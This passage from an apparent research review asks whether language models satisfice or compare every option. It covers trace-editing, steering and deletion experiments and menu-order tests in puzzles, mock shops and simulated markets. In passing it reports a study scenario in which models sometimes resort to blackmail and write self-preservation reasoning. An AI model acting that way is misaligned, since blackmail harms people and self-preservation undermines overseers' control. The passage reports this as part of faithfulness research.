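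A model forced to answer may not do so immediately either. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models, when cut off very early, carry on reasoning in the space meant for the answer. Datta and colleagues avoid this in their multiple-choice task by supplying everything up to the option letter, so the next token has to be the choice.

A forced answer can also repeat the text just before the cut. Garcia found that models with 3 to 7 billion parameters usually followed a wrong answer stated at the end of a trace, even when the reasoning before it was correct, while a 32-billion-parameter model almost never did. If a small model has just written that B is good enough, its forced answer may be B for that reason alone. A researcher could check for this by comparing the forced answers from cuts made just before and just after such a verdict.

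*Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes three questions about a trace: whether the model keeps writing after its answer is available, whether the written premises support that answer, and whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation. Forced answer completion addresses only the first question.

An unchanged answer is therefore compatible with a real comparison. Suppose a model's first guess is C, and it then weighs all six flats and finds nothing better. Its trajectory is C throughout, as it would be for a model that would have chosen C whatever it wrote about the others. If F were worth 10, only the model that was really comparing would switch to F at the end. The trajectory from the original menu cannot show which model would switch. Recording the probability of each option at every cut would help a little, since C could rise from 30% to 95% without ever losing the lead.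 But even a steady rise would not show whether the comparison caused it.

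## Testing whether the written comparison decides the choice

A researcher can test whether a written comparison influenced the choice by changing the trace's description of the flats and checking whether the choice changes too.

### Four edits and their predicted effects

Suppose two models choose among six flats, A to F, worth 5, 7, 9, 6, 8 and 4. One satisfices with a threshold of 7, so it writes about A and B and takes B. The other compares all six and takes C. A researcher can edit either model's reasoning trace by changing a flat's stated value, reversing a verdict, or deleting or adding an assessment.

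After most of these edits, the researcher should delete the rest of the trace and let the model continue from the edit, because the old text would contradict the new. But if the edit deletes the assessment of a flat, a model that can keep writing may assess that flat again. In that case, the researcher should keep the rest of the trace except the final decision and make the model answer immediately.

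If the text decides the choice, the edits should have these effects:

| Edit | Satisficing model | Comparing model |
|---|---|---|
| Raise A's stated value from 5 to 8 | Takes A | Still takes C |
| Lower C's stated value from 9 to 7 | Trace never reaches C | Takes E |
| Change "B is good enough" to "B is not good enough" | Takes C | Still takes C |
| Change "C is better than B" to "B is better than C" | Trace has no such sentence | Takes E |
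| Delete the assessment of the chosen flat | No clear prediction, as the trace contains no acceptable flat | Takes E |
| Delete the assessment of a rejected flat | Still takes B | Still takes C |
| Add an assessment of E before that of B | Takes E | Still takes C |
| Add an assessment of C after that of B | Keeps B, or switches to C | Trace already covers C |

Raising A's value separates the two rules well, and small steps would also locate the threshold. The satisficer should reject A at 6 and accept it at 7, while the comparer should not choose A until its value passes 9. Deleting a rejected flat is much less useful, because neither model's choice should change.

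Adding C after the satisficer has accepted B is not a decisive test either. The satisficer would never have looked at C on its own, but now that it has the information without having to search, it has no reason to ignore it.

A model may choose differently on two runs of the same prompt, so testing each edit takes many runs. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), for example, compares 100 responses per question with and without a hint inserted into the reasoning.

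### What drives moves in four-in-a-row

Chen and colleagues used the search trees they extracted from four-in-a-row traces to test which parts of a written search predict the move. They scored board positions by how central each side's pieces were and how many unblocked lines of two, three or four it had. They then compared several ways of choosing a move from these scores.

A "myopic" model scores the position immediately after each candidate move and ignores everything the trace says about later moves. A full-tree model scores the positions at the end of each written line of play and works backward, assuming that each side picks its best move. A third model mixes the two:

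value = (1 − γ) × score of the current position + γ × value worked back from later positions

Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic model, and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree model.

The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data. When the two predictions differed, only the myopic model was right on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree model on 512. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every language model. Earlier research on people playing the same game found that the full-tree model predicted moves better.

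The result could depend on how Chen and colleagues scored positions, so they repeated the analysis with more generic features. The myopic model still fitted better every time, but γ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three language models, so later moves may have had some influence on their choices.

The trace's list of candidate moves did matter, since the myopic model, which considers only those candidates, beat a version that ignored the trace and scored every legal move. But all of these models assume that the player compares its candidates and tends to choose the one with the highest value, as in full comparison with errors. Chen and colleagues did not fit a rule that stops at the first good enough move, and "myopic" here means looking one move ahead, not ending the search early.

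They also tested causation directly by deleting paragraphs from the traces of three language models, then closing the reasoning and asking for a move. They always removed the paragraphs containing the final decision, since the model could otherwise repeat it. The table shows how often the move changed.

| Other text removed | Share of moves that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0–2.1% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
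| Everything about the rejected move with the most text | 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.4% |
| Text about the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only the player's own next move | 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5% |
| The same, but with deeper paragraphs restored as well | 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4% |

Deleting all the text about the chosen move clearly has an effect, but the models still picked the same move 40–68% of the time, presumably because they still had access to the board. Deleting the text about a rejected move had a tiny effect. Both choice rules predict this, so it does not show that the comparison played no part in the choice. Knowing which move the models switched to would help, because a model that compares moves should switch to its second choice, but Chen and colleagues report only whether the move changed.

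The evidence on deeper lines of play is also incomplete, because the restored paragraphs can include verdicts such as "this move looks strong", which the model may have reached by working through later moves. If so, restoring the verdict would also restore the result of that deeper search. The prediction results largely address this problem, because verdicts based on later moves should have favoured the full-tree model.

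A reasoning trace can describe a more extensive search than the one the model uses to choose. For example, a model choosing among six flats could describe daily life in each and still decide on rent alone. Coverage can therefore include flats whose written assessments did not affect the choice.

### Edits towards a known answer

An edit may change the answer just by confusing the model. A stricter test is to predict the new answer in advance. For example, raising E's stated value to 10 should make a comparer choose E, not just any flat other than C.

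Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) applied this test to questions about made-up names in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* The model had to follow a chain of two to six facts from one name to the next, writing down each name. The researchers replaced one of these names, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The prompt also contained facts about the replacement, so the researchers knew where the new chain should end. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases.

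In a second test, they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations where it had written the name with those from a run in which it had written the replacement. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at a random position. They could expect at most about 83%, the success rate when they changed the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt.

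Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text makes the written steps look more important than they are, especially on easy questions. The gap between the two tests was 20 percentage points for two-step chains and 7 for six-step chains. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the swapped activations did not always fit when the two names differed in length. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps as chains got longer, with the success rate of activation swaps falling from 68% to 30%.

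The grid-world experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* is closer to a choice from a menu, because the agent picks one of four moves. The researchers took reasoning from one decision and put it after the prompt for another. When forced to answer, the agent gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move that fitted the inserted reasoning, and 13–17% to the move it had originally made.

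They also inserted a single sentence stating that the agent's second-favourite move was correct. The agent always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. But the sentence endorsing the second-favourite move supplied a conclusion, so the switches may show only that the agent follows conclusions it is given. Changing E's rent and leaving the model to work out the consequences would better test whether it compares the options.

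### Inserting a whole counter-argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a complete argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue, testing 12 open-weight models. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer to each of 7,186 questions across seven tasks, including mathematics, code and law. The researchers counted only cases where the argument opposed the model's original position.

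A model counted as faithful only if its reasoning and answer agreed, or it explained any change of position, both with and without the inserted argument. The argument also had to change either the model's answer or the conclusion of its reasoning. The models failed this test in 49.7% of cases.

Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, so the result does not mean that the argument had no effect half the time. These inconsistencies include what the researchers call silent corrections, in which the answer departs from the reasoning without explanation. If a model did this when choosing a flat, its trace might rank flat E first while its answer was flat C, and a reader could not tell from the trace what decided the choice.

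The share of faithful cases was 24% for code, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal decisions. The researchers suggest that a model has to fix a wrong step to finish a calculation, whereas a legal question allows several defensible arguments. Choosing a flat is probably more like the legal questions. Models also ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the score from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other.

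Tests like this are hard to run on commercial models because their developers often use signature checks that make the reasoning difficult to alter. When Han, Lee and Do pasted the argument into the conversation instead, the models frequently treated it as something the user had written.

### Answers fixed before the trace

Written reasoning can also change an answer that the model could reach without it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of yes/no questions. One set asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed their answers to these questions 2–14% of the time. When they replaced it with reasoning for the opposite answer, the models changed their answers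 52–78% of the time.

A model that picked C at a glance might also switch to E after reading an inserted paragraph favouring E. The switch would show that text can affect the choice. Showing that the original text affected it requires deleting some of that text.

Deletion tests also need a control. In *Why2Speak*, cutting the reasoning short changed many of the model's decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Some of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the usual format. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so its content had some influence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses a different control, comparing cuts at steps it classed as confabulated with cuts at other steps in the same trace. Cuts at confabulated steps were more likely to preserve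 or improve accuracy, which suggests that the model had often settled on its answer by then.

Cox and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations just before the reasoning began. They measured how well the probe separated future "yes" answers from "no" answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Its scores were lowest on logic puzzles, at 0.69–0.88, where the reasoning generally improved accuracy the most.

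The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found while the model wrote its response. This flipped answers more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. To justify its new answer, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other traces, the model wrote correct facts and then drew the opposite conclusion from the one they supported.

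Esakkiraja and colleagues got similar results with two reasoning models deciding whether to call a tool. At the strongest setting, steering flipped 11–79% of decisions, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the push. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true/false task flipped none. In one case a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. After steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

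A probe alone would not show that an early answer causes the choice, because information can be present in a model without affecting what it does. In the grid world, researchers could tell how decided the agent was from its activations near the end of the reasoning. But steering those activations towards a particular move worked only 3.6% of the time, no better than steering in a random direction. Replacing the whole internal state over the last 12 tokens worked 20.8% of the time, far less often than adding one sentence.

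Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found a similar gap between the presence of internal features and their influence on the answer. They removed features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. This lowered the probability of the answer, while removing random other features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap between the two sets of active features predicted the size of the drop poorly, since high overlap made a large drop only 8% more likely than usual.

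Successful steering is better evidence of a cause, but Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have biased the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) addresses this problem using choices between risky prospects. In several tasks, steering a model only during its reasoning shifted its choices about as much as steering it throughout, which suggests that much of the influence passed through the reasoning.

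Steering also fails on some models. Cox and colleagues had almost no success steering the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, even on the anachronism questions, where the probe still scored above 0.9. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. Esakkiraja and colleagues' results show that this is not true of every reasoning model or every decision.

### Unnatural edits and repaired errors

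An edit may have no effect because the model would never have written it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. They then had the model generate many sentences at the same point and chose ones with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

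Even if a researcher types "B is not good enough" and the model takes flat B anyway, the written verdict may still affect the choice. It would be better to have the model assess B repeatedly and use an assessment that rejects it. This could take a very large number of attempts if the model nearly always accepts B.

The handwritten sentence in the grid world worked well, probably because the agent had to answer immediately. The models in the blackmail scenario could keep reasoning and dismiss the inserted text. Requiring an immediate answer may therefore exaggerate an edit's influence, and allowing a long continuation may hide it.

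A model can also reintroduce a deleted idea as it continues reasoning. Macar and colleagues kept regenerating the reasoning until an idea no longer appeared, then measured the effect on the decision. Removing statements about self-preservation was easy and had almost no effect, while plans were harder to remove and had a larger effect. A researcher who deletes the assessment of C and lets the model continue should check that C does not reappear later.

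Sometimes the model notices an inserted error and corrects it. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first reasoning step in a GPT-4o agent and reports that about 77% of answers stayed essentially the same. Khanzadeh takes this as proof that the reasoning was for show, but also notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction and returned to its original view, which means it was using its reasoning in those cases. The audit covered only 30 traces, too few to support a general conclusion.

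The definition in *RFEval* has the same problem. If a model openly explains what is wrong with the inserted argument and returns to its original answer, neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, so it counts as unfaithful.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) shows that a model can resist a false rationale and still benefit from its own reasoning. The researchers gave a model pairs of actions in simulated household tasks and inserted a false rationale for the worse one. The original model followed the rationale in 81.75% of 400 cases. After training to judge actions critically, the model followed it in 28.25%. The trained model's accuracy still fell from 86.5% to 80.75% when it had to choose without reasoning.

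Larger models are often better at correcting errors in reasoning text. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted errors into mathematical reasoning for 13 models. Arithmetic mistakes reduced the accuracy of small models by 50–60% but did much less harm to large ones. If a large model's choice stays the same after a value in its written comparison is altered, that is therefore weaker evidence that the comparison had no effect, because the model may have corrected the value.

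A researcher can make repairs harder or easier to spot. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes one test that ends the reasoning right after the inserted error. Another test hides the original question, so the model has to answer from the corrupted text. Similarly, a researcher could hide the menu of flats once the model had finished its trace. If the model then ignored a changed value, it could not have reread the original description to do so.

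*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) has the model continue from an altered version of its own reasoning, and measures whether it recovers and how much extra text it needs. A longer continuation after a change to B's value would suggest that the model had detected the change, even if the text didn't mention it.

### Graded options and single right answers

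These tests can distinguish satisficing from full comparison only if several options are good enough and one of them is best. If only one answer is acceptable, both rules lead to the same choice. The table shows what kind of choice each study used.

| Study | Choice | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Options of graded value, or a judgment of merit** | | |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 36 squares on a board | Deleted paragraphs |
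| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | Four moves, some better than others | Inserted and transplanted text, changed activations |
| *Sparks of Rationality* | Risky prospects | Changed activations |
| Macar and colleagues | Whether to interview a candidate, or to use blackmail | Regenerated text |
| **One right answer, or mostly so** | | |
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | Name at the end of a chain | Replaced names, changed activations |
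| *RFEval* | Questions in seven tasks | Inserted arguments |
| Cox and colleagues | Yes or no | Replaced reasoning, changed activations |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether to call a tool | Changed activations |
| *Agentic Critical Training* | Better of two actions | Inserted rationale |
| Wang and colleagues | Benchmark questions | Removed internal features |
| Khanzadeh | Factual and mathematical questions | Reversed first step |

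Gilg and colleagues' experiment on pairs of tasks also belongs in the first group, though they changed activations on the task descriptions and did not test written reasoning.

Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read one résumé at a time and measured how each kind of sentence in its reasoning changed the probability of an interview. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified, for example, lowered that probability. These interview decisions resemble the judgment a satisficer makes about each option, but the model never had to choose between candidates, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have stopped at the first suitable one.

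The four-in-a-row and grid-world experiments offered several options at once, but neither changed the stated value of a single option and then let the model draw its own conclusion. That edit would best distinguish a model that satisfices from one that compares every option.

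## Changing the order and quality of options in puzzles, shops and markets

Unlike editing a trace, changing the options requires no access to the model's reasoning, because the experimenter looks only at its choices. These tests therefore also work on commercial models that hide their reasoning and on models whose traces are unfaithful.

### Three changes to the menu

The six flats, A to F, are worth 5, 7, 9, 6, 8 and 4. An experimenter can reorder the list, improve a flat that comes after the point where a satisficer would stop, or change the value of an early flat so that it crosses the threshold. The table shows how three models would respond. One satisfices with a threshold of 7, one compares all six flats accurately, and one has an extreme position bias and always takes the second flat on the list.

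| Change to the menu | Satisficing | Full comparison | Always second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | C | B |
| Swap B and E | E | C | E |
| Raise F from 4 to 10 | B | F | B |
| Raise A from 5 to 6 | B | C | B |
| Raise A from 5 to 7 | A | C | B |
| Lower B from 7 to 6 | C | C | B |

Raising F's score is the most direct test of full comparison. A model that compares every flat should switch to F, while a satisficer will already have stopped at B. The experimenter should also try raising A to 10, in case the model gives no weight to whatever made F better. If the improvement changes the choice when made to A, at the top of the list, but not when made to F, at the bottom, the model probably responds to quality only until it finds an acceptable flat.

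The satisficer and the model that always takes the second flat make the same choices in the first three rows. Their choices differ in the last two, because the satisficer takes A when A is good enough and rejects B when B is not.

None of these changes can detect Rubinstein and Salant's two-grade chooser, which reads every flat but takes the first suitable one. Detecting it still requires a record of what the model inspected.

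### A jump or a steady advantage

Most position biases are milder than always taking the second flat. A model might compare all six flats, with some random error, but give the first one a bonus b. If the errors follow the formula for full comparison with errors, with s = 1, the probability of choosing A when it comes first is

exp(v_A + b) / [exp(v_A + b) + Σ exp(vⱼ)], summing over the other five flats.

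The table shows how often each model would choose A as its value rises from 4 to 10, with the other flats unchanged.

| A's value | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing with a threshold of 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Comparison with errors, no bias | 0.4% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 19% | 39% | 64% |
| Comparison with errors, bonus of 2 for first place | 3% | 8% | 19% | 39% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
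| Always first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The satisficer's choice changes abruptly at the threshold, whereas the bonus multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 7.4 whatever the flat's value.

In practice the jump may be less sharp, because a model's threshold could vary from one decision to the next, as Caplin, Dean and Martin assumed for their students. The satisficer's row would then rise gradually and could look much like the row with the bonus. Improving a later flat would still distinguish the two models. If C rises from 9 to 10, the model with the bonus chooses a 7-point A 23% of the time, down from 39%. A satisficer that accepts A doesn't reach C, so its rate should stay the same.

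A satisficer with a very low threshold is harder to identify. If its threshold is 3, it takes the first flat in every column of the table, as the always-first model does. The experimenter would have to start with a flat that scores below 3 to tell the two apart.

### Puzzles with several right answers

Hou and Tang tested the effect of order in experiments published in November 2026. Their main task was to match five entities one-to-one with five values, using a list of facts such as "E1 is not in V2" that left two, four or six valid solutions. They also removed clues from 48 logic-grid puzzles so that each had two to four solutions. They mainly used Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, and ran some of the tests on the larger gpt-oss-120b.

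Each model tended to repeat the same solution. On problems with six solutions, the most common one made up 58–72% of a model's valid answers, compared with about 26% if it had chosen evenly among them. The models could usually find the other solutions. When extra facts ruled out all but one, they gave it 95–100% of the time on average, even if they rarely gave it otherwise.

Hou and Tang compared two search procedures to explain the favourites. Both fill in one entity at a time, try its values in the order the prompt states them, back up when no value fits, and stop at the first complete solution. One takes the entities in name order, while the other starts with the entity that has the fewest possible values.

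They formed this hypothesis on earlier data, then drew 48 new problems, presented each in four ways, and recorded every prediction before running the models. The test used the roughly 150 presentations on which the two procedures, fewest-values search and name order, predicted different solutions. In the three main models, 42–48% of answers matched the fewest-values search and 11–16% matched name order. Across these models and gpt-oss-120b, the fewest-values search led by 26–40 percentage points. The entity with the fewest possible values is also the one the facts mention most often, so the models may have picked it for its frequent mentions instead of counting possibilities.

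In the next experiment, Hou and Tang changed the order of the values and replaced their labels with arbitrary words, so that a model couldn't fall back on a familiar sequence such as V1, V2, V3. Reversing the order in which the prompt introduced the values moved 38–42 percentage points of answers towards the solution that a search would now reach first. Reversing the order of each entity's excluded values moved only 4–7 points. A search should produce this difference, because it tries the values in the order given but has to check all the exclusions wherever they appear.

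The models also followed instructions about search order. Telling them which entities and values to try first increased, by 39–72 percentage points, the share of answers giving the solution that the specified search would reach first.

This is strong evidence that search order affects which answer a model gives. It is weaker evidence of satisficing, because both procedures stop at the first solution, so the 26–40 point advantage reflects the order of the search and not what ends it. The prompt also said that any valid solution was acceptable, so even a model inclined to compare solutions had nothing to gain from finding a second.

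Two other results give some indication that the models stop searching early. Asking them to choose uniformly at random among the valid solutions barely changed how evenly their answers were spread, but shuffling the puzzle's presentation made the spread much more even. A model that reports the first solution it finds would behave this way, because shuffling changes its search order and the instruction does not. However, the instruction could also have had little effect because language models are poor at choosing randomly.

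The models could search further when told to. When asked to list every solution before picking one at random, OLMo and gpt-oss-20b spread their answers more evenly, though OLMo's share of valid answers fell by about 20 points, and Qwen3-1.7B's answers became less varied. A better test of when models stop searching would give each solution a different score and ask for the highest-scoring one. Models that satisfice would still tend to give the first solution with an acceptable score, while models that compare every solution would give the best one wherever it came in the search.

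Hou and Tang also checked when the answer formed. They cut 24 traces per model at every tenth of their length, let the model continue 16 times from each cut, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Unlike forced answer completion, this lets the model keep reasoning. On problems with four solutions, the median share of continuations that gave the original answer first reached 90% at 40% of the way through the trace for Qwen3-1.7B, 50% for OLMo and 80% for gpt-oss-20b. With six solutions, reaching 90% took 70–80% of the trace.

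That share rose by 11–44 points around the place where the model first tried out a value, as in "Suppose E4 = V2". The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that these answers formed while the model was writing. Datta and colleagues, by contrast, found that tool choices were nearly always in place before the writing began. When the models had to answer almost immediately, without written reasoning, their share of valid answers fell by 57–86 points. A trace may therefore be a better record of search for a puzzle like this than for a choice among short product descriptions.

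### Shops that show everything at once

Products differ in quality, so shopping experiments can test whether a model passes over a better option. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES, where an agent picks one product from a page showing two rows of four. Across eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional tags.

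The table gives the share of choices that their estimates imply for each position if all eight products were identical.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, left to right | 11%, 27%, 23%, 15% | 37%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 13%, 8%, 20%, 17% |
| Bottom row, left to right | 3%, 8%, 7%, 5% | 13%, 4%, 4%, 4% | 9%, 6%, 14%, 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, and for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 a place there offset roughly a doubling of the price. But none of the patterns looks like satisficing in reading order, which would make each position less popular than the one before it. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle of the top row, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the right-hand side of the page. A satisficer that started elsewhere on the page could produce either pattern, but Aguiar and colleagues proved that satisficing can explain any choice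 frequencies if the search order is free to vary.

The statistical model behind these estimates cannot detect a threshold because it assumes that a position adds the same amount to a product's appeal whether the product is good or bad. This is the steady advantage in the earlier table. A researcher could look for a threshold by checking whether the top row helps only products above a certain quality.

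The position biases persisted when Allouah and colleagues gave the models a plain text list instead of a visual layout. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 most favoured the first position, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias did change after an update, from the bottom row in the preview version to the top row in the official release, so these results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

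Allouah and colleagues also ran tests in which one product was slightly better than seven otherwise identical ones. These tests resemble improving an option beyond the stopping position. A satisficer that found the ordinary product acceptable would take the first one it examined, so it would miss the better one seven times out of eight (87.5%) if the better one were equally likely to be in any position. When the better product's rating was only 0.1 higher, GPT-4.1 missed it about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. The older GPT-4o missed it 72% of the time, much closer to the satisficer's rate.

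Larger differences in rating or price reduced the errors. This fits error-prone full comparison better than satisficing, since a satisficer that stops at an ordinary product never learns how much better another one is. GPT-4o's high failure rate might also mean that it considered a difference of 0.1 too small to matter.

### The price of first place

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, October 2026) comes even closer to moving an early option across a threshold. The researchers showed models two matched products side by side and asked which one they would recommend. They then raised the price of one product in steps until the model chose it only half the time. They mainly wanted to measure the influence of sales claims such as "Recommended by audio experts", but they also ran the test without any claims, which let them express the effect of being first as a difference in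 price.

When the two products were equivalent and cost the same, every model nearly always chose the first. The models then differed in how much extra they would pay for it:

- Price-sensitive models, a group that includes GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, gave it up at a premium of 3.2% or less.
- GPT-4o mini gave it up at 14%.
- Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B still preferred it at a premium of more than 80%.

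The price-sensitive models probably compared both prices and used position to break near-ties, rather than satisficing. The products cost from about $50 to $300, so a satisficer would need a different price limit for each product, always within about 3% of its starting price.

Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option about 97% of the time, seemingly because of a position bias that price could not overcome. But a satisficer indifferent to price would also keep choosing the first product. Making that product plainly unsuitable could distinguish satisficing from position bias, but raising its price cannot.

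The study also shows why averages can mislead. Each product came first in half the trials, so a model that always took the first would choose each product 50% of the time and appear indifferent between them. Researchers therefore have to report the results for each position separately.

### Shops that keep a record of the search

In the puzzles, in ACES and in the price study, the model receives every option at once, so no log can show which ones it considered. Three other environments hide some details until the agent takes an action:

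- Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, describe ABxLab, released in September 2025, in which each of two products has its own page in a separate browser tab. The log can show which tabs the agent opened and how far it scrolled.
- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, describe MemoryArena, released in February 2026, in which the agent clicks on a product to see its details. The log shows each click.
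- Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market, released in October 2025, in which the agent has to message a business to learn its prices and amenities. The log shows which businesses it contacted.

If an agent writes that it compared the details of five products but opened only one, the log contradicts the trace. But a log can't show that the agent weighed everything it opened, and an agent may reject some options from their titles alone.

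### Two products in separate tabs

Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models in ABxLab. For some of these models, the table shows how many percentage points being viewed first added to a product's chance of being chosen. A negative number means that the model favoured the product viewed second. The last column shows results for products with matched ratings and prices.

| Model | Original products | Matched ratings and prices |
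|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +93 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | −5 (not significant) |
| o3 | +13 (not significant) | −4 (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 (not significant) | −24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 (not significant) | −47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −21 (not significant) | −51 |

When ratings and prices were matched, 12 of the 17 models significantly favoured the product they viewed second. Satisficing predicts the opposite, because a satisficer that finds the first product acceptable doesn't need to open the second. The exception is a satisficer that rejects both products and takes the last one.

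When the original products differed, most models strongly preferred the one with the higher rating. When the ratings were equal, price usually mattered much more. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product, for example, rose from 30 to 93 points. To choose this way, a model has to use the ratings and prices of both products. The pattern suggests that these models compared the products one attribute at a time and used viewing order mainly to break ties.

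GPT-4.1 Nano is the clear exception. It took the first product almost every time, and ratings and prices had no significant effect on its choice. That could be position bias or satisficing with a very low threshold. The products in each pair were similar in price and rating, so the model rarely saw a very poor first option. A log showing that it usually opened the second tab would count against satisficing, because a satisficer would have stopped at the first product.

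The researchers also gave the original product pairs to 30 people, who each made 50 choices. They were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a product when they viewed it first, but this difference was not statistically significant.

### Buying the first match or going back

An example from MemoryArena shows how a log can reveal more about an agent's search than its final choice does. The agent had to buy a brightening gel cream from a list of five products, preferably the cheapest. GPT-5-mini searched, opened the first option, a $19.99 cream, and bought it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash opened the same cream, went back, looked at the other options and bought the fifth, which was cheaper.

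He et al. call GPT-5-mini's behaviour satisficing, and its log fits that description. It inspected one of the five products and bought it without inspecting any of the others. The other two agents searched the full list. The product they chose came last, so a satisficer with a strict enough price limit would have produced the same log, but the written remark that the first cream was good and that the agent should check the others fits comparison better.

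The example doesn't show how often each model stops early. Because the instructions were to prefer the lowest price, GPT-5-mini's early stop looks more like a mistake than a reasonable way to save effort. Across all the benchmark's shopping tasks, GPT-5-mini made 58% of its purchases correctly, compared with 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76% for Gemini 3 Flash. But those tasks also require the agent to remember earlier purchases, so the gap may have little to do with when each model stops searching.

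### First offers in a simulated market

In the market that Bansal and colleagues built, some agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A shopping agent searches for businesses, messages some of them, receives offers and pays for one. It is told to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

The researchers tested two kinds of order effect. In the first test, the search results listed three identical businesses in different positions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small open-weight model Qwen3-4B favoured the third position, choosing it 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

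The second test examined the order in which offers arrived, and every model showed a strong bias toward the first offer. The agents took it 60–100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, which had the weakest bias, took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's only 13%.

Satisficing would explain the contrast between the two tests. An agent can look past a position in the search results without effort, but it has to wait for offers to arrive before it can compare them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents took the first acceptable offer without really comparing.

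However, they do not report whether the rival offers differed in value. If the offers were equally good, as the businesses in the listing test were, the customer lost nothing by taking the first, and an agent that compared all three could have used arrival time to break the tie. If the later offers were cheaper, taking the first would be much stronger evidence against full comparison. An agent that paid before seeing the other offers stopped early, while one that had all three and still took the first may have had a position bias.

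Prices did vary in the main experiment, where success was measured as the customer's benefit minus the price paid. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement, so they probably considered price to some extent. Satisficing could still explain this, because the agents knew the average total price of the items their customer wanted and could have accepted the first offer below it.

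Bansal and colleagues also varied the number of search results from three to 100. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many the search returned. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently contacted them all. Most models therefore cannot have compared every business's prices and amenities. This doesn't show that they were satisficing, since an agent might also contact a fixed number of businesses or pick the most promising ones from their descriptions.

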